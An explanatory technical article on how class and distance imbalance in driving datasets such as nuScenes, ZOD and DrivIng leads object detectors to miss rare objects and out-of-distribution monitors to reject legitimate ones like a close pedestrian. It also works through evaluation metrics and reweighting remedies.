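# How training data composition makes out-of-distribution detection fail in automated driving perception

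## Perception, operating limits and out-of-distribution inputs

The perception system of an automated vehicle turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of objects, each with a class and a position. An object detector does much of this work. It is a trained model that takes in an image or a laser scan and outputs boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Engineers train it on recorded, labelled examples, and it tends to work best on inputs that resemble them. Some designs therefore add a monitor, the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects those that score above a threshold. The monitor usually learns what is familiar from the same recordings. When those recordings have few examples of a situation, the object detector may miss an object, and the monitor may reject a correct detection.

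### One frame, from camera to brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake. If a car moving at 10 km/h is 4 m from a pedestrian standing in front of it, it will reach her in about 1.4 seconds. The car's radar detects an object, and SMIRK calculates the time to collision. Because that time is short, SMIRK passes the latest camera frame to the object detector, which draws a box around her and labels it "pedestrian". The frame then goes to the OOD detector. If it passes, SMIRK applies a rule check, such as whether the pedestrian is on the ground, and then issues the brake command.

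In this example the failure occurs at the OOD detector. At 4 m a person fills most of the height of the image, and the training recordings contain very few people at that size. The object detector correctly detects the person, but her unfamiliarity score exceeds the threshold, so the software discards the detection and the car does not brake.

### The operating domain and the training data

Whether it was a mistake to discard her depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the designers' written description of the roads, speeds, weather, light and road users for which they build the system. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that the car industry generally takes its definition of an ODD from the standard SAE J3016. If the ODD includes pedestrians at walking distance in daylight, the system has to deal with her.

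The training distribution is the mix of objects, distances and conditions from which the training examples came. Unlike an ODD, it isn't written down in advance, and developers only have a sample of it. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch point out that people describe an ODD in terms of weather, road features and traffic participants, while the model learns from pixels or laser points. An input can therefore be inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, or the reverse, as this map shows.

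| | Many training examples | Few or no training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | An adult crossing 40 m ahead in daylight | The same adult 4 m ahead; a rare traffic sign |
| Outside the ODD | Snow scenes in the data for a car that may drive only in clear weather | A Chinese traffic sign, for a car meant for Europe |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses two traffic signs to illustrate different causes of failure. The review draws the operational design domain (ODD) as one region and the part of it that the model covers as a smaller region inside. A rare sign falls outside the smaller region because data collection fell short. The other sign falls in a gap within the smaller region, where the data were adequate but training went wrong, for example because engineers chose the settings with the best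 overall score and the resulting model had not learned that sign. Both failures look the same from the road, so a missed rare object is, on its own, weak evidence that a shortage of data caused the miss.

Inputs end up in the lower left cell more easily than one might expect. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 synthetic training images for an aircraft runway detector against the stated limits of a landing approach. They found that 7,868 of the images, about 64%, were within those limits, and removed the rest before training. Their diagram places the training distribution entirely within the ODD because developers normally collect data to represent the ODD, though they acknowledge that in theory neither has to contain the other.

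### Three things that share one name

Writers apply "out-of-distribution" to at least three situations, and the right response differs between them.

One kind of out-of-distribution input is an object from a class that nobody labelled. The appearance of new classes is called semantic shift, and *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines it by label sets that do not overlap, so the new label has a training probability of zero. Many detection datasets lack riders of electric scooters, for example, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector to class them as pedestrians. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), many detection tasks target semantic shift.

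When a known class appears in a new condition, the input looks different but its correct label stays the same. This is called covariate shift, and the standard example is a model trained on daytime images and used at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate shift and the shift to unknown classes as separate axes, since a scene can involve either or both, as with an unknown vehicle at noon, a familiar one at midnight, or an unknown one at midnight. Detectors do not separate the two shifts very well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading methods of the time relied heavily on changes in appearance, although they were meant to detect new classes, and so could easily reject known classes that merely looked different.

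An input can also be a rare but legitimate example of a known class, such as a wheelchair user or the pedestrian at 4 m. The label exists and the weather is ordinary, but the training data contain a few such examples among many thousands of others.

Whether the close pedestrian is OOD depends on the definition. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) counts as in-distribution anything drawn from the same distribution as the training set. She qualifies, because that distribution produced a few examples like her. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, counts an input as OOD if its probability density under the training distribution falls below some small value ε, which includes rare inputs as well as unseen ones. She may well be OOD under that definition. A working monitor has a finite sample and a threshold, so in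 practice it can only apply something much closer to the second definition than to the first.

The rare case is therefore the hard one. When an object belongs to a class the system isn't meant to handle, the designers want the system to reject it. When a condition is new, they can often name it and test for it directly. Dario and colleagues do something similar with four simple image properties (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges), flagging any image with a value in the extreme tail of the training data. Neither approach works for the rare case, which the system must handle because it falls within the ODD. The training data contain few examples of it, and a monitor that outputs a single number may give the pedestrian at 4 m the same score as a piece of debris.

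Work on image classification with very uneven class counts describes the same problem. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes how samples of rare classes are treated as OOD and how OOD samples are mistaken for members of common classes. *MARVEL* (2026), on medical images, argues that many methods confuse unfamiliar inputs with inputs that are only scarce in the training data. That explanation fits the pedestrian well, but it comes from work on classifiers and needs separate evidence for road scenes, which contain many objects at many distances.

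Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the dataset it is compared with. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) therefore define a corner case as an input with a probability of roughly zero under the training data. Under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once the training data contains enough examples of it. They object to older lists that sort scenes by how odd they look to a person. One such list classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although, according to the paper, the BMW and Daimler systems that take over the driving under limited conditions operate only in traffic jams.

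### Two errors and what they do to a brake

An OOD detector makes a false rejection when it discards an object the system was meant to handle, and a false acceptance when it lets through an object the system was not trained to handle. The ODD defines which objects the system is meant to handle, so rejecting the close pedestrian is a false rejection however few examples like her the training data contains.

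When an emergency brake acts only if the object detector and the monitor agree, a false rejection by the monitor means the vehicle does not brake for a person. A false acceptance causes unnecessary braking only if the detector has already mistaken an object for a pedestrian. In a workshop, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated unnecessary braking as somewhat less severe but almost uncontrollable, since the driver has no chance to counteract it. On those ratings, it seems reasonable for a monitor to miss a few pedestrians if that greatly reduces unnecessary braking. But the rating for missed pedestrians assumes an attentive driver, and it would have to be much worse for a vehicle without one.

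Developers first have to decide what the monitor should detect. *ImageNet-OOD* separates new-class detection from failure detection, which means detecting when the model's output is wrong. In the opening example, the frame was unusual but the object detector's answer was correct, so a perfect failure monitor would not have flagged it. Dario and colleagues want to reserve the name "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input and its metadata, and to call those that read the model's internal features or outputs "out-of-model-scope" monitors. Most of the literature uses "OOD detector" for both.

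### Reading the metrics

To score an object detector, we first need to decide when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual test is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. A common threshold is 0.5, but Dario and colleagues use a stricter 0.7 for runways. Recall is the share of real objects for which the detector finds a correct box, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. The labels can be misleading, as in an example from Borg and colleagues where a box on a real pedestrian counts as a false positive because its intersection over union with the labelled box is only 0.3, although braking would have been right.

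In an invented example, the test images contain twenty pedestrians, nineteen of them between 20 and 60 m away and one at 4 m. They also contain ten upright rubbish bins, a class that nobody labelled. The object detector draws a box round each of the thirty objects and classifies them all as pedestrians. Its recall is 20/20, or 100%, and its precision is 20/30, or 67%.

Average precision takes the confidence scores into account. One sorts the boxes from most to least confident, notes the precision at each real pedestrian in the list, and averages those values over all the pedestrians. If the nineteen distant pedestrians come first, then the ten bins, then the pedestrian at 4 m, precision is 1 at each of the first nineteen pedestrians and 20/30 at the last. Average precision is then (19 + 0.67)/20, or 0.98, so ranking the nearest pedestrian below ten rubbish bins lowers it by less than 0.02.

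The OOD detector gives each box an unfamiliarity score. (Many papers, including *ImageNet-OOD*, reverse the scale so that a high score means familiar.) The nineteen distant pedestrians score between 0.05 and 0.40. Nine bins score between 0.50 and 0.70, and the tenth scores 0.30, lower than four of the pedestrians. The pedestrian at 4 m scores 0.80.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown object gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known one. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect separation. Here the bin has the higher score in 186 of the 20 × 10 = 200 pairs, so AUROC is 0.93.

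The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) is the share of unknown objects that pass the monitor when the threshold is set so that 95% of known objects pass. In this example, a threshold of 0.40 passes nineteen of the twenty pedestrians and one of the ten bins, so FPR95 is 10%. Some papers instead treat the unknown objects as the positives. The monitor must then detect at least 95% of the bins, which here means all ten, and FPR95 is the share of pedestrians it wrongly rejects, which is five in twenty, or 25%. Because the same scores can give different results, readers have to check which convention a paper uses.

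| | Object detector alone | With the OOD detector, threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on pedestrians | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Boxes on bins | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Precision | 67% | 95% |
| Recall, all distances | 100% | 95% |
| Recall within 10 m | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The first four rows make this look like a good monitor, but a 95% threshold allows it to reject one pedestrian in twenty, and the metric doesn't show which ones. If people at close range make up 5% of the test data or less, the monitor could reject all of them and stay within that limit. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it would have to rise to 0.80 to accept the close pedestrian in the example, and the monitor would then accept all ten bins too. Abrecht and colleagues object that average metrics weigh every object equally, although nearby ones usually matter more for safety. They call for evaluation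 on slices, which are subsets of the data that share an attribute such as distance. Hodge and colleagues ask developers to state OOD requirements as a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The example suggests that such a requirement should also name the slice.

Dario and colleagues score monitors by their effect on the system. Safety gain is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor filters out, residual hazard is the proportion it lets through, and availability cost is the proportion of safe situations it wrongly rejects. The term "cost" suits a landing aid, at least while a pilot can carry on without it. In an emergency brake, a rejection cancels the braking, so a failure to brake for a pedestrian 4 m away would be counted as an availability cost.

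## Which objects driving datasets contain, and at what distance

In the opening example, the monitor rejected a pedestrian at 4 m because its training recordings contained very few people that close. Some datasets have this shortage, typically those recorded on rural roads or motorways. Others have many nearby objects and few distant ones. The mix depends on where and how fast the car drove, which scenes the developers kept, what the sensors could detect and what the annotators were told to label.

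### How the mix arises

*nuScenes* is a useful dataset to trace from recording to labelling, because its developers describe each step and *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) counts it among the most widely used driving datasets. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) report in *nuScenes* that they drove two small electric cars around dense parts of Boston and Singapore and kept 15 hours of recordings, covering 242 km at an average of 16 km/h.

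That speed affects the distances. A driver who keeps a two-second gap is 9 m behind the next car at 16 km/h and 72 m behind it at 130 km/h. A slow city recording will therefore have many vehicles close ahead. A motorway recording will have far fewer, apart from those passing in the next lane, and hardly any pedestrians at any distance.

The objects in a dataset also depend on where it was recorded. Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, traced the origins of 191 datasets, including 40 from the United States, 24 from Germany and 16 from China. They point out that electric scooters are far more common in China than in Germany, so a model trained only on German roads may struggle to recognise them. Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, give pets as an example of something common in everyday life that appears in very few driving frames.

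Developers then choose which recordings to keep. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about five and a half hours, from their 15 hours of recordings. They looked for busy junctions, construction sites, jaywalkers and rare classes such as ambulances and animals. nuScenes therefore probably has more rare objects per hour than ordinary driving, but the class counts below are still extremely uneven.

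Labelling rules exclude some of the objects that the sensors recorded. In nuScenes, annotators labelled an object if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. The number of lidar points falls with distance, from up to 12,000 on a labelled object 3 m away to up to about 100 on one 80 m away. Cars also return more points than pedestrians or bicycles, because they are larger and reflect better. A minimum point count will therefore tend to exclude pedestrians and cyclists at shorter distances than cars, and a higher minimum would exclude them at even shorter distances.

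The Zenseact Open Dataset (ZOD), recorded in 14 European countries, uses a different annotation rule. According to Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023), in *Zenseact Open Dataset*, annotators drew a flat box around every object in the camera image, but added a three-dimensional box only if the object was also visible to the lidar. Flat boxes have no measured distance, so a faraway cyclist visible only to the camera would count towards the class total but be missing from the distance statistics.

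A camera's limited field of view can also exclude nearby objects. KITTI, an older dataset from Karlsruhe, has labels only for objects in the frontal view, and its camera covers 90°. Someone standing on a pavement 5 m to the side of the camera's path leaves that view when she is 5 m ahead, or about 7 m away in a straight line. Unless she steps towards the road, the dataset will never have a label for her any closer than that.

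### Many frames of few objects

Datasets usually report their size in boxes, but one object can account for many boxes. For *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded an 18 km route three times, by day, at dusk and at night, and labelled every object ten times a second. They report about 1.2 million boxes. Each object has a track number that links its boxes from frame to frame, and the track counts for the twelve classes add up to 12,048. Each tracked object therefore has about a hundred boxes on average, mostly showing it from slightly different positions. The track count may itself overstate the number of distinct objects, since a car parked beside the route all day could have a new number on each drive.

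Rare classes have far fewer distinct objects than labelled boxes. nuScenes has 503 wheelchair boxes, according to *data card nuScenes*, a copy of the dataset's own statistics. At two labelled frames a second, a wheelchair that stays in view for a whole 20-second scene produces 40 boxes, so the 503 boxes could come from as few as thirteen wheelchairs. The true number is probably higher, because most objects leave the view sooner.

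Labelling more frames per second increases a dataset's box count without adding objects. The Waymo Open dataset has 12 million boxes and nuScenes has 1.4 million, a difference that Caesar and colleagues attribute mostly to Waymo's labelling rate of ten frames a second, compared with two for nuScenes. Keeping every fifth frame would leave Waymo with about 2.4 million boxes. Preliminary analysis by Caesar and colleagues suggested that software can quite reliably fill in the boxes between frames labelled twice a second, so the extra frames may not add much variety.

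ZOD's developers chose variety over continuity. Its main part consists of 100,000 separate frames, so labelled objects can't be followed over time. The area around the recording locations totals 705 km². By the same measure, Waymo Open covers 76 km², Argoverse 2 17 km² and nuScenes 5 km².

### Counts by class

The simplest measure of class imbalance is the ratio between the most common class and the rarest. This ratio is easy to misread because it depends on how finely the developers divided the classes and whether they counted bounding boxes or individual objects.

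| Dataset and unit | Classes | Commonest to rarest |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, boxes | 8 | 36 to 1 |
| nuScenes, boxes, all classes | 23 | about 10,000 to 1 |
| nuScenes, boxes, detection benchmark | 10 | below 50 to 1 |
| nuImages, boxes, regrouped for one experiment | 11 | 62 to 1 |
| DrivIng, tracks | 12 | 1,700 to 1 |

Class counts are far more balanced in KITTI than in nuScenes. Caesar and colleagues attribute the difference to the finer classes in nuScenes, which separate ambulances from other vehicles and children from adults. Scale AI, which labelled nuScenes, lists 493,322 boxes for cars, so a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between cars and ambulances, the rarest class, implies about fifty ambulance boxes. A dataset with eight broad classes could contain just as few ambulances, but its ratio would not show this because they would be counted with other vehicles.

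The ratio within nuScenes drops from 10,000 to below 50 because Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes for the detection benchmark and removed those with fewer than 10,000 boxes. Cars have 493,322 boxes, so that minimum alone keeps the ratio below 50. The removed classes include wheelchairs, pushchairs, animals, debris and ambulances. A detector trained on the benchmark's ten classes has no label for a wheelchair. In the previous section's terms, the wheelchair has gone from a rare case to a new class, even though wheelchairs are as common on the road as before.

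The benchmark merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class. Only 2,066 of that class's roughly 220,000 boxes show children, which is less than 1%. A developer who checks only the benchmark's class totals will not find out that children are scarce.

Researchers who reuse a dataset often make similar cuts. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) used nuImages, the companion set of camera images, for an experiment that merged emergency vehicles into the car class and dropped animals because they were too rare. That left 202,947 training boxes for cars and 3,285 for trailers, the rarest remaining class. These choices are reasonable for comparing model designs but would be bad for finding out what a vehicle may fail to recognise.

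Waymo Open sorts its 12 million boxes into only four classes, which give little information about rare objects. Argoverse 2 and ZOD have finer classes. Alibeigi and colleagues report that vehicles outnumber animals in ZOD by orders of magnitude.

Embacher and colleagues avoided the problem of differing class lists by making their own. Their annotators searched all 423,798 images taken from eleven existing datasets, including nuScenes and KITTI, for 90 kinds of rare object or scene. The work took eight months and averaged more than a minute per image, and each image was reviewed at least twice. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 (about one in 1,400) of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50.

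Driving datasets already contain many rare objects that have no bounding box. KITTI's developers labelled eight classes, yet the search found 47 of the 90 rare classes in its images. nuScenes had 56, and only a dataset of traffic-sign photographs had all 90. Detector training ordinarily treats unlabelled objects as background, so extra labelling might help with some of these gaps without new recordings, though it won't help much for a class that appears in only fifty images.

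Embacher and colleagues also compared the class counts in SearchAD with those in CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes that its developers selected in advance. Classes in CODA appear roughly a tenth as often as the common classes in an ordinary driving dataset, and many SearchAD classes are ten times rarer still. Selection makes such collections useful for testing, but their proportions greatly overstate how often a car will meet rare objects on the road.

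### Counts by distance

Liu and colleagues plotted the number of labelled objects against distance for six datasets and described the curves in words. Alibeigi and colleagues calculated the distance within which 99.9% of labelled objects lie.

| Dataset | 99.9% of objects lie within | Shape of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 91 m | Leans towards close objects |
| nuScenes | 141 m | Rich at short range, then falls quickly |
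| Waymo Open | 80 m | Many objects at near and middle distances |
| ONCE | 81 m | More even across its range |
| Argoverse 2 | 214 m | Wide, with some boxes beyond 200 m |
| ZOD | 245 m | Wide, with some boxes beyond 200 m |

A system trained only on Waymo Open would learn from almost no labelled objects beyond 80 m. This is a serious gap for motorway driving, because a car at 130 km/h covers 80 m in 2.2 seconds. ZOD was designed with motorway driving in mind and includes recordings made at speeds of up to 133 km/h.

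DrivIng, whose route includes city streets, suburbs and motorway, is one of the few datasets with published percentages of boxes by distance. About 60% of its boxes lie within 50 m and about 90% within 100 m, and tens of thousands are farther away.

None of these figures settles how many objects lie within 10 m. "Short range" in the survey covers tens of metres, and a dataset can be rich at 30 m and thin at 4 m. Most published curves are also too coarse to read off the first few metres, so a developer who needs that number has to count the boxes. (Distance is itself only a stand-in for urgency, and an audit in a later section sorts objects by time to collision instead.)

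### What geometry predicts

A rough calculation gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose the sensors cover a flat, open area out to 80 m and objects are spread evenly over it. The number of objects within a distance *r* is then proportional to the area of a circle, πr². The share within 10 m is

(π × 10²) / (π × 80²) = (10/80)² = 1.6%.

A narrower field of view doesn't change this result, because it removes the same fraction of both circles.

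Suppose instead that the objects are spread evenly along a line, such as a straight road. The number within *r* is then proportional to *r*, so the share within 10 m is 10/80, or 12.5%, which is eight times the share under the first assumption. A finding that 5% of a dataset's objects lie within 10 m falls between the two, so it isn't surprising and doesn't by itself show that anyone collected the data badly.

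The share of close objects depends just as much on the outer limit of the labels. If the labels reach 245 m, as in ZOD, the same calculations give 0.17% for the plane and 4.1% for the line. A long-range dataset can have a small share of close objects and still contain more of them than a smaller, short-range dataset, so developers should look at the number of close objects as well as their share.

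DrivIng can be used to check the two models, though only at larger distances. About two thirds (60/90) of its objects within 100 m are within 50 m, whereas the line model predicts half and the plane model a quarter. The real objects are therefore more concentrated near the car than either model predicts.

Several factors likely reduce the count of labeled objects at long range and so raise the share nearby. Nearby objects hide distant ones, especially on streets lined with parked cars. Distant objects also return fewer lidar points, so annotators miss them or have no instruction to label them. Bends in the road and buildings further limit how far the sensors can see.

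In the first few metres, however, other influences reduce the number of objects. Drivers keep a gap to the vehicle ahead and try to keep away from pedestrians. In nuScenes and ZOD, the recording car also occupies the first few metres ahead of the coordinate origin, because both datasets place that origin at the middle of the rear axle. A developer who counts objects "within 10 m" needs to know whether the distance starts at the axle, the sensor or the bumper.

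The counts also change when the car's speed varies. A car that passes a stationary pedestrian at constant speed spends equal time on every metre of the approach, as in the line model. If it stops at a crossing and people walk past 5 m ahead for 30 seconds, labelling ten frames a second gives 300 frames with people at close range. Caesar and colleagues note that most of the nuScenes data comes from intersections, which may partly explain its many nearby objects. A car on a rural road rarely has to wait like this, and its recordings can easily contain almost no one within 10 m.

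### Empty combinations

Separate tables of classes and distances can both look adequate even when the dataset lacks an important combination of the two. In the following invented dataset of 10,000 boxes, 5% mark cyclists and 10% of all boxes are within 10 m.

| | Within 10 m | Beyond 10 m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,000 | 8,500 | 9,500 |
| Cyclists | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

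If class and distance were unrelated, 5% of the 1,000 close boxes, or 50, would be expected to show cyclists. None do, because every close box is a car in the next lane or in a queue. The row and column totals would be the same if all 500 cyclists were within 10 m. Someone who has only the totals can't tell the two datasets apart, but a detector or monitor trained on the first dataset has no examples of cyclists at the distance where a mistake leaves the least time to react.

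Class and distance are related in real recordings as well. Alibeigi and colleagues found that object distances in ZOD resemble those in Argoverse 2 overall. They also found that ZOD has more vehicles at very long range and fewer distant "vulnerable vehicles", a group that includes bicycles, motorcycles and wheelchairs. In nuScenes, labels for pedestrians and bicycles become sparse beyond 100 m, while those for cars continue to about 200 m. Cars are the largest class, so an overall distance curve mostly describes them.

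Rare objects also tend to be small in the image. In SearchAD, the group that contains balls, wheeled walkers, shopping trolleys and traffic cones has a median box smaller than 28 × 28 pixels. In the nuScenes front camera, a walker 0.9 m high would appear 28 pixels tall at about 37 m and about 100 pixels tall at 10 m. The 37 m figure is only a guide for the group, because smaller objects such as balls appear 28 pixels tall at shorter distances. But many of the few examples probably show the object from far away, and close views must be rarer than the class count suggests.

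Each further attribute divides the data into smaller groups. DrivIng has a class for pedestrians who use wheelchairs or electric mobility aids, with five tracks against 8,502 for cars. Rößle and colleagues report that none of the five is in the night recording, and that the dusk recording has no animals. Dividing the data by three times of day and four distance bands gives twelve combinations for each class. For the wheelchair and mobility-aid class, the four night combinations are empty, and all the data for the other eight comes from five tracks.

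## Why detectors trained on skewed class counts miss rare objects

A detector trained on a recording like DrivIng, which has thousands of cars but only five wheelchair or mobility-aid users, can miss the next wheelchair user for two reasons. Training gives the rare class a low starting probability, so the detector reports it only on strong evidence. Five people are also too few to show how much wheelchair users vary in appearance. Engineers can correct the first problem by changing how training weights the classes, but correcting the second requires information that the recording doesn't contain.

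### How common classes dominate training

During training, software runs the detector on a batch of labelled images and compares its outputs with the labels. A loss function turns each error into a number ℓ, and the software adds these numbers up over all *N* examples:

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N

The training algorithm adds up the model's errors on a batch of examples. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the model's internal settings to reduce that total. It makes a small change in that direction and moves on to the next batch. A class with 200 times as many examples contributes, on average, 200 times as many terms to the total.

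Suppose a dataset contains 200 adults for every child, and the model classifies each person as one or the other. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The model calculates its probabilities from raw scores called logits. If it starts by giving each class a probability of 0.5, each child pushes the "child" logit up by 0.5 and each adult pushes it down by 0.5. In one pass, the 201 people therefore push it up by 0.5 and down by 100.

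The upward and downward pushes on the "child" logit during training balance when the average predicted probability of "child" equals the share of children in the data, which is 1/201 with 200 adults for every child. A model that had learned nothing about appearance would give every pedestrian that probability, so its "child" logit would be ln 200, or about 5.3, below its "adult" logit.

### The offset from Bayes' rule

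The same offset remains after the model has learned what children look like. For an image *x*, Bayes' rule gives

P(child | x) / P(adult | x) = [p(x | child) / p(x | adult)] × (1/200).

The term in square brackets is the evidence, meaning how much more often children produce such an image than adults do. "Child" wins only if the evidence exceeds 200 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

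logit(child) − logit(adult) = ln(evidence) − 5.3.

If a training set has 200 adults for every child, and an image of a child is 50 times more typical of children than of adults, the model's odds for "child" are 50 to 200, which is a probability of 20%. With equal numbers of adults and children in training, the odds for the same image would be 50 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

This isn't a malfunction. If the road has the same mix as the data, the rule produces the fewest wrong labels overall. But it treats calling a child an adult as no worse than the reverse. A designer who thought it 200 times worse would cancel the offset exactly. The mix also varies from place to place. Outside a school there might be two adults for every child, and the right offset there would be ln 2, or 0.7. (The derivation assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, which is only roughly true of real networks.)

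### How the object disappears

The detector in the example finds the child but labels her "adult" with a score of 0.8. This error may matter little for braking and more for predicting what she will do next.

A detector can also split its score for a rare object among several classes. A mobility scooter might score 0.28 as a pedestrian, 0.25 as a bicycle and 0.20 as a motorcycle. If the software keeps only boxes that score above 0.3, it discards all three, and the planner receives no detection of the scooter.

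Third, the detector may classify the object as background. Many detectors make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class at every position in the scene, and most positions are empty. If a class occurs at one position in 100,000, the offset against it is ln 100,000, or about 11.5. When the evidence for every class is weak, the detector reports no object. Unlabeled objects are even more likely to be missed, because they count as background in training and the model learns to ignore them.

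Wrong-class errors are the easiest to measure. Peri's doctoral thesis, *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception* (2026), examined the labels a detector gave to objects in nuScenes. The detector most often confused fine-grained classes with the dominant class in their group, such as emergency vehicles with cars. This comparison leaves out objects with no detection nearby, so it can't show how many the detector treated as background. It also matches boxes to objects within 2 m, so some bicycles may have counted as cars because they stood next to one.

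### Changing the weight of rare examples

The simplest remedy is resampling, which means training on rare examples more often. If each child appears 200 times as often, the classes are balanced and the offset disappears. Multiplying each child's loss by 200 has the same effect on average. Either way, the model learns from the same few children and may memorise them. Repeating a frame with one child also repeats every adult in it. According to Peri, resampling leads to more false reports of rare classes, because the training mix no longer matches the real one.

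The class-balanced loss, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a milder weight. For a class with *n* examples the weight is

w = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ),

where β is a constant slightly below 1. The idea is that each further example of a class adds less new information. With β = 0.9999, a class with 1,000 examples gets about ten times the weight of one with 200,000, instead of 200 times. The result depends on what the developer counts. A thousand boxes of thirteen wheelchairs contain much less information than a thousand boxes of different ones.

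Focal loss ignores class counts and reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right:

ℓ = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p.

If the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of 200 adults and 0.1 for one child, the adults account for 90% of the total cross-entropy loss. Under focal loss with γ = 2, they account for 10%. But focal loss also increases the influence of labelling errors, because a mislabelled adult is a hard example too.

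Logit adjustment removes the offset. After training, the software subtracts τ × ln π from each class's logit, where π is the class's share of the training data and τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1, the logit for "child" rises by 5.3 relative to "adult", and the child with evidence of 50 to 1 gets the right label. The correction also produces more false "child" reports. If 2% of adults look more like children to the model, it labels four adults as children for every real child, so at most one "child" report in five is correct.

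All these remedies need a class label to define what is rare, apart from focal loss. Shrivastava, Zhang and colleagues, in *DatasetEquity*, instead group whole images by appearance and give more weight to images from small groups:

w = (η + (1 − p)^γ) / (η + 1).

*p* is the size of an image's group divided by the size of the largest group, and η and γ are constants. With the main settings, η = 1 and γ = 5, the rarest images get at most twice the weight of the most common ones.

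Shrivastava and colleagues report that their weighting improved cyclist detection by over 200% on KITTI, whose training set has 28,742 cars and 1,627 cyclists. Average precision for moderately difficult cyclists, measured in bird's-eye view, rose from 1.99% to 6.11%, so the detector was still very poor at locating them. Average precision for cars fell from 22.56% to 21.37%. On the larger nuScenes dataset, the gains were about 1%. When the researchers switched off the class-balanced sampling normally used on nuScenes, their weighting improved the dataset's combined detection score by 10.6% but reduced mean average precision by 2.6%.

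### Pasting objects into other scenes

Copy-paste augmentation cuts the laser points of a labelled object out of one scene and inserts them into another. This makes rare objects more frequent and gives them new surroundings, but every pasted excavator is a copy of one already in the recording.

Pasting changes the class mix, so some developers switch it off for the last few passes through the data to end training on the real proportions. Peri tested this on three detectors, switching pasting off for the last five of 20 passes. For CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, accuracy on rare classes rose from 4.3% to 7.4%, while accuracy on common ones fell from 77.1% to 73.8%. The other two detectors got worse on both rare and common classes, and one of them, PointPillars, lost 12 points on the common ones.

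Generated objects can add variety that copying existing ones can't. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used image-generation software to add construction vehicles, motorcycles and bicycles to nuScenes scenes, with matching lidar points. A camera-lidar detector's accuracy rose from 54.0% to about 60% on bicycles and stayed similar on common classes. Automatic checks rejected objects with the wrong class, size or appearance. Without those checks, a lidar-only detector did worse overall than with plain copy-paste.

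### Measured gaps between common and rare classes

Most results on rare classes in 3D detection come from a version of nuScenes with 18 classes. The most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest, and the ratio is higher across all 23 classes. Peri divides the classes into common ones with over 50,000 labels, medium ones with 5,000 to 50,000 and rare ones with fewer than 5,000. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the labelled object's centre, and the score is an average over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m.

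Much of the progress since the first results has come from using cameras. One method keeps a lidar detection only if a camera-based detector has found something nearby. A later method, late fusion, matches lidar boxes with 2D boxes in the camera image and combines their scores. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) adds OWL, a vision-language model that finds objects in images from a text description. Its developers trained it on over 10 billion image-text pairs from the web.

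| System | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, lidar only | 76.4% | 43.1% | 3.5% |
| CenterPoint with added coarse labels and a camera filter | 77.1% | 49.0% | 9.4% |
| Late fusion with a flat-box camera detector | 77.9% | 59.4% | 20.0% |
| FOMO-3D with a camera detector trained on driving images | 80.1% | 55.6% | 12.2% |
| FOMO-3D with OWL | 79.9% | 59.6% | 27.6% |

Accuracy on common classes barely changed, while accuracy on rare ones rose eightfold from a very low base. The derivation above suggests that cameras help by providing enough evidence to outweigh the class imbalance. nuScenes has about 100 adults for every child, and a sparse set of laser points will rarely favor "child" over "adult" by more than 100 to 1. A camera image also shows clothing, proportions and faces, which can help distinguish the two. Peri's lidar-only detector scored 0.1% on children. The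 camera filter raised that to 5.3%, late fusion reached 8.8%, and FOMO-3D reached 29.8%, against 90.7% for adults.

Detectors also mistake common objects for rare ones. When Peri stopped counting "child" boxes on other kinds of pedestrian as mistakes, the filtered detector's score for children rose from 5.3% to 15.2%, so many of its false detections of children were evidently boxes on other pedestrians.

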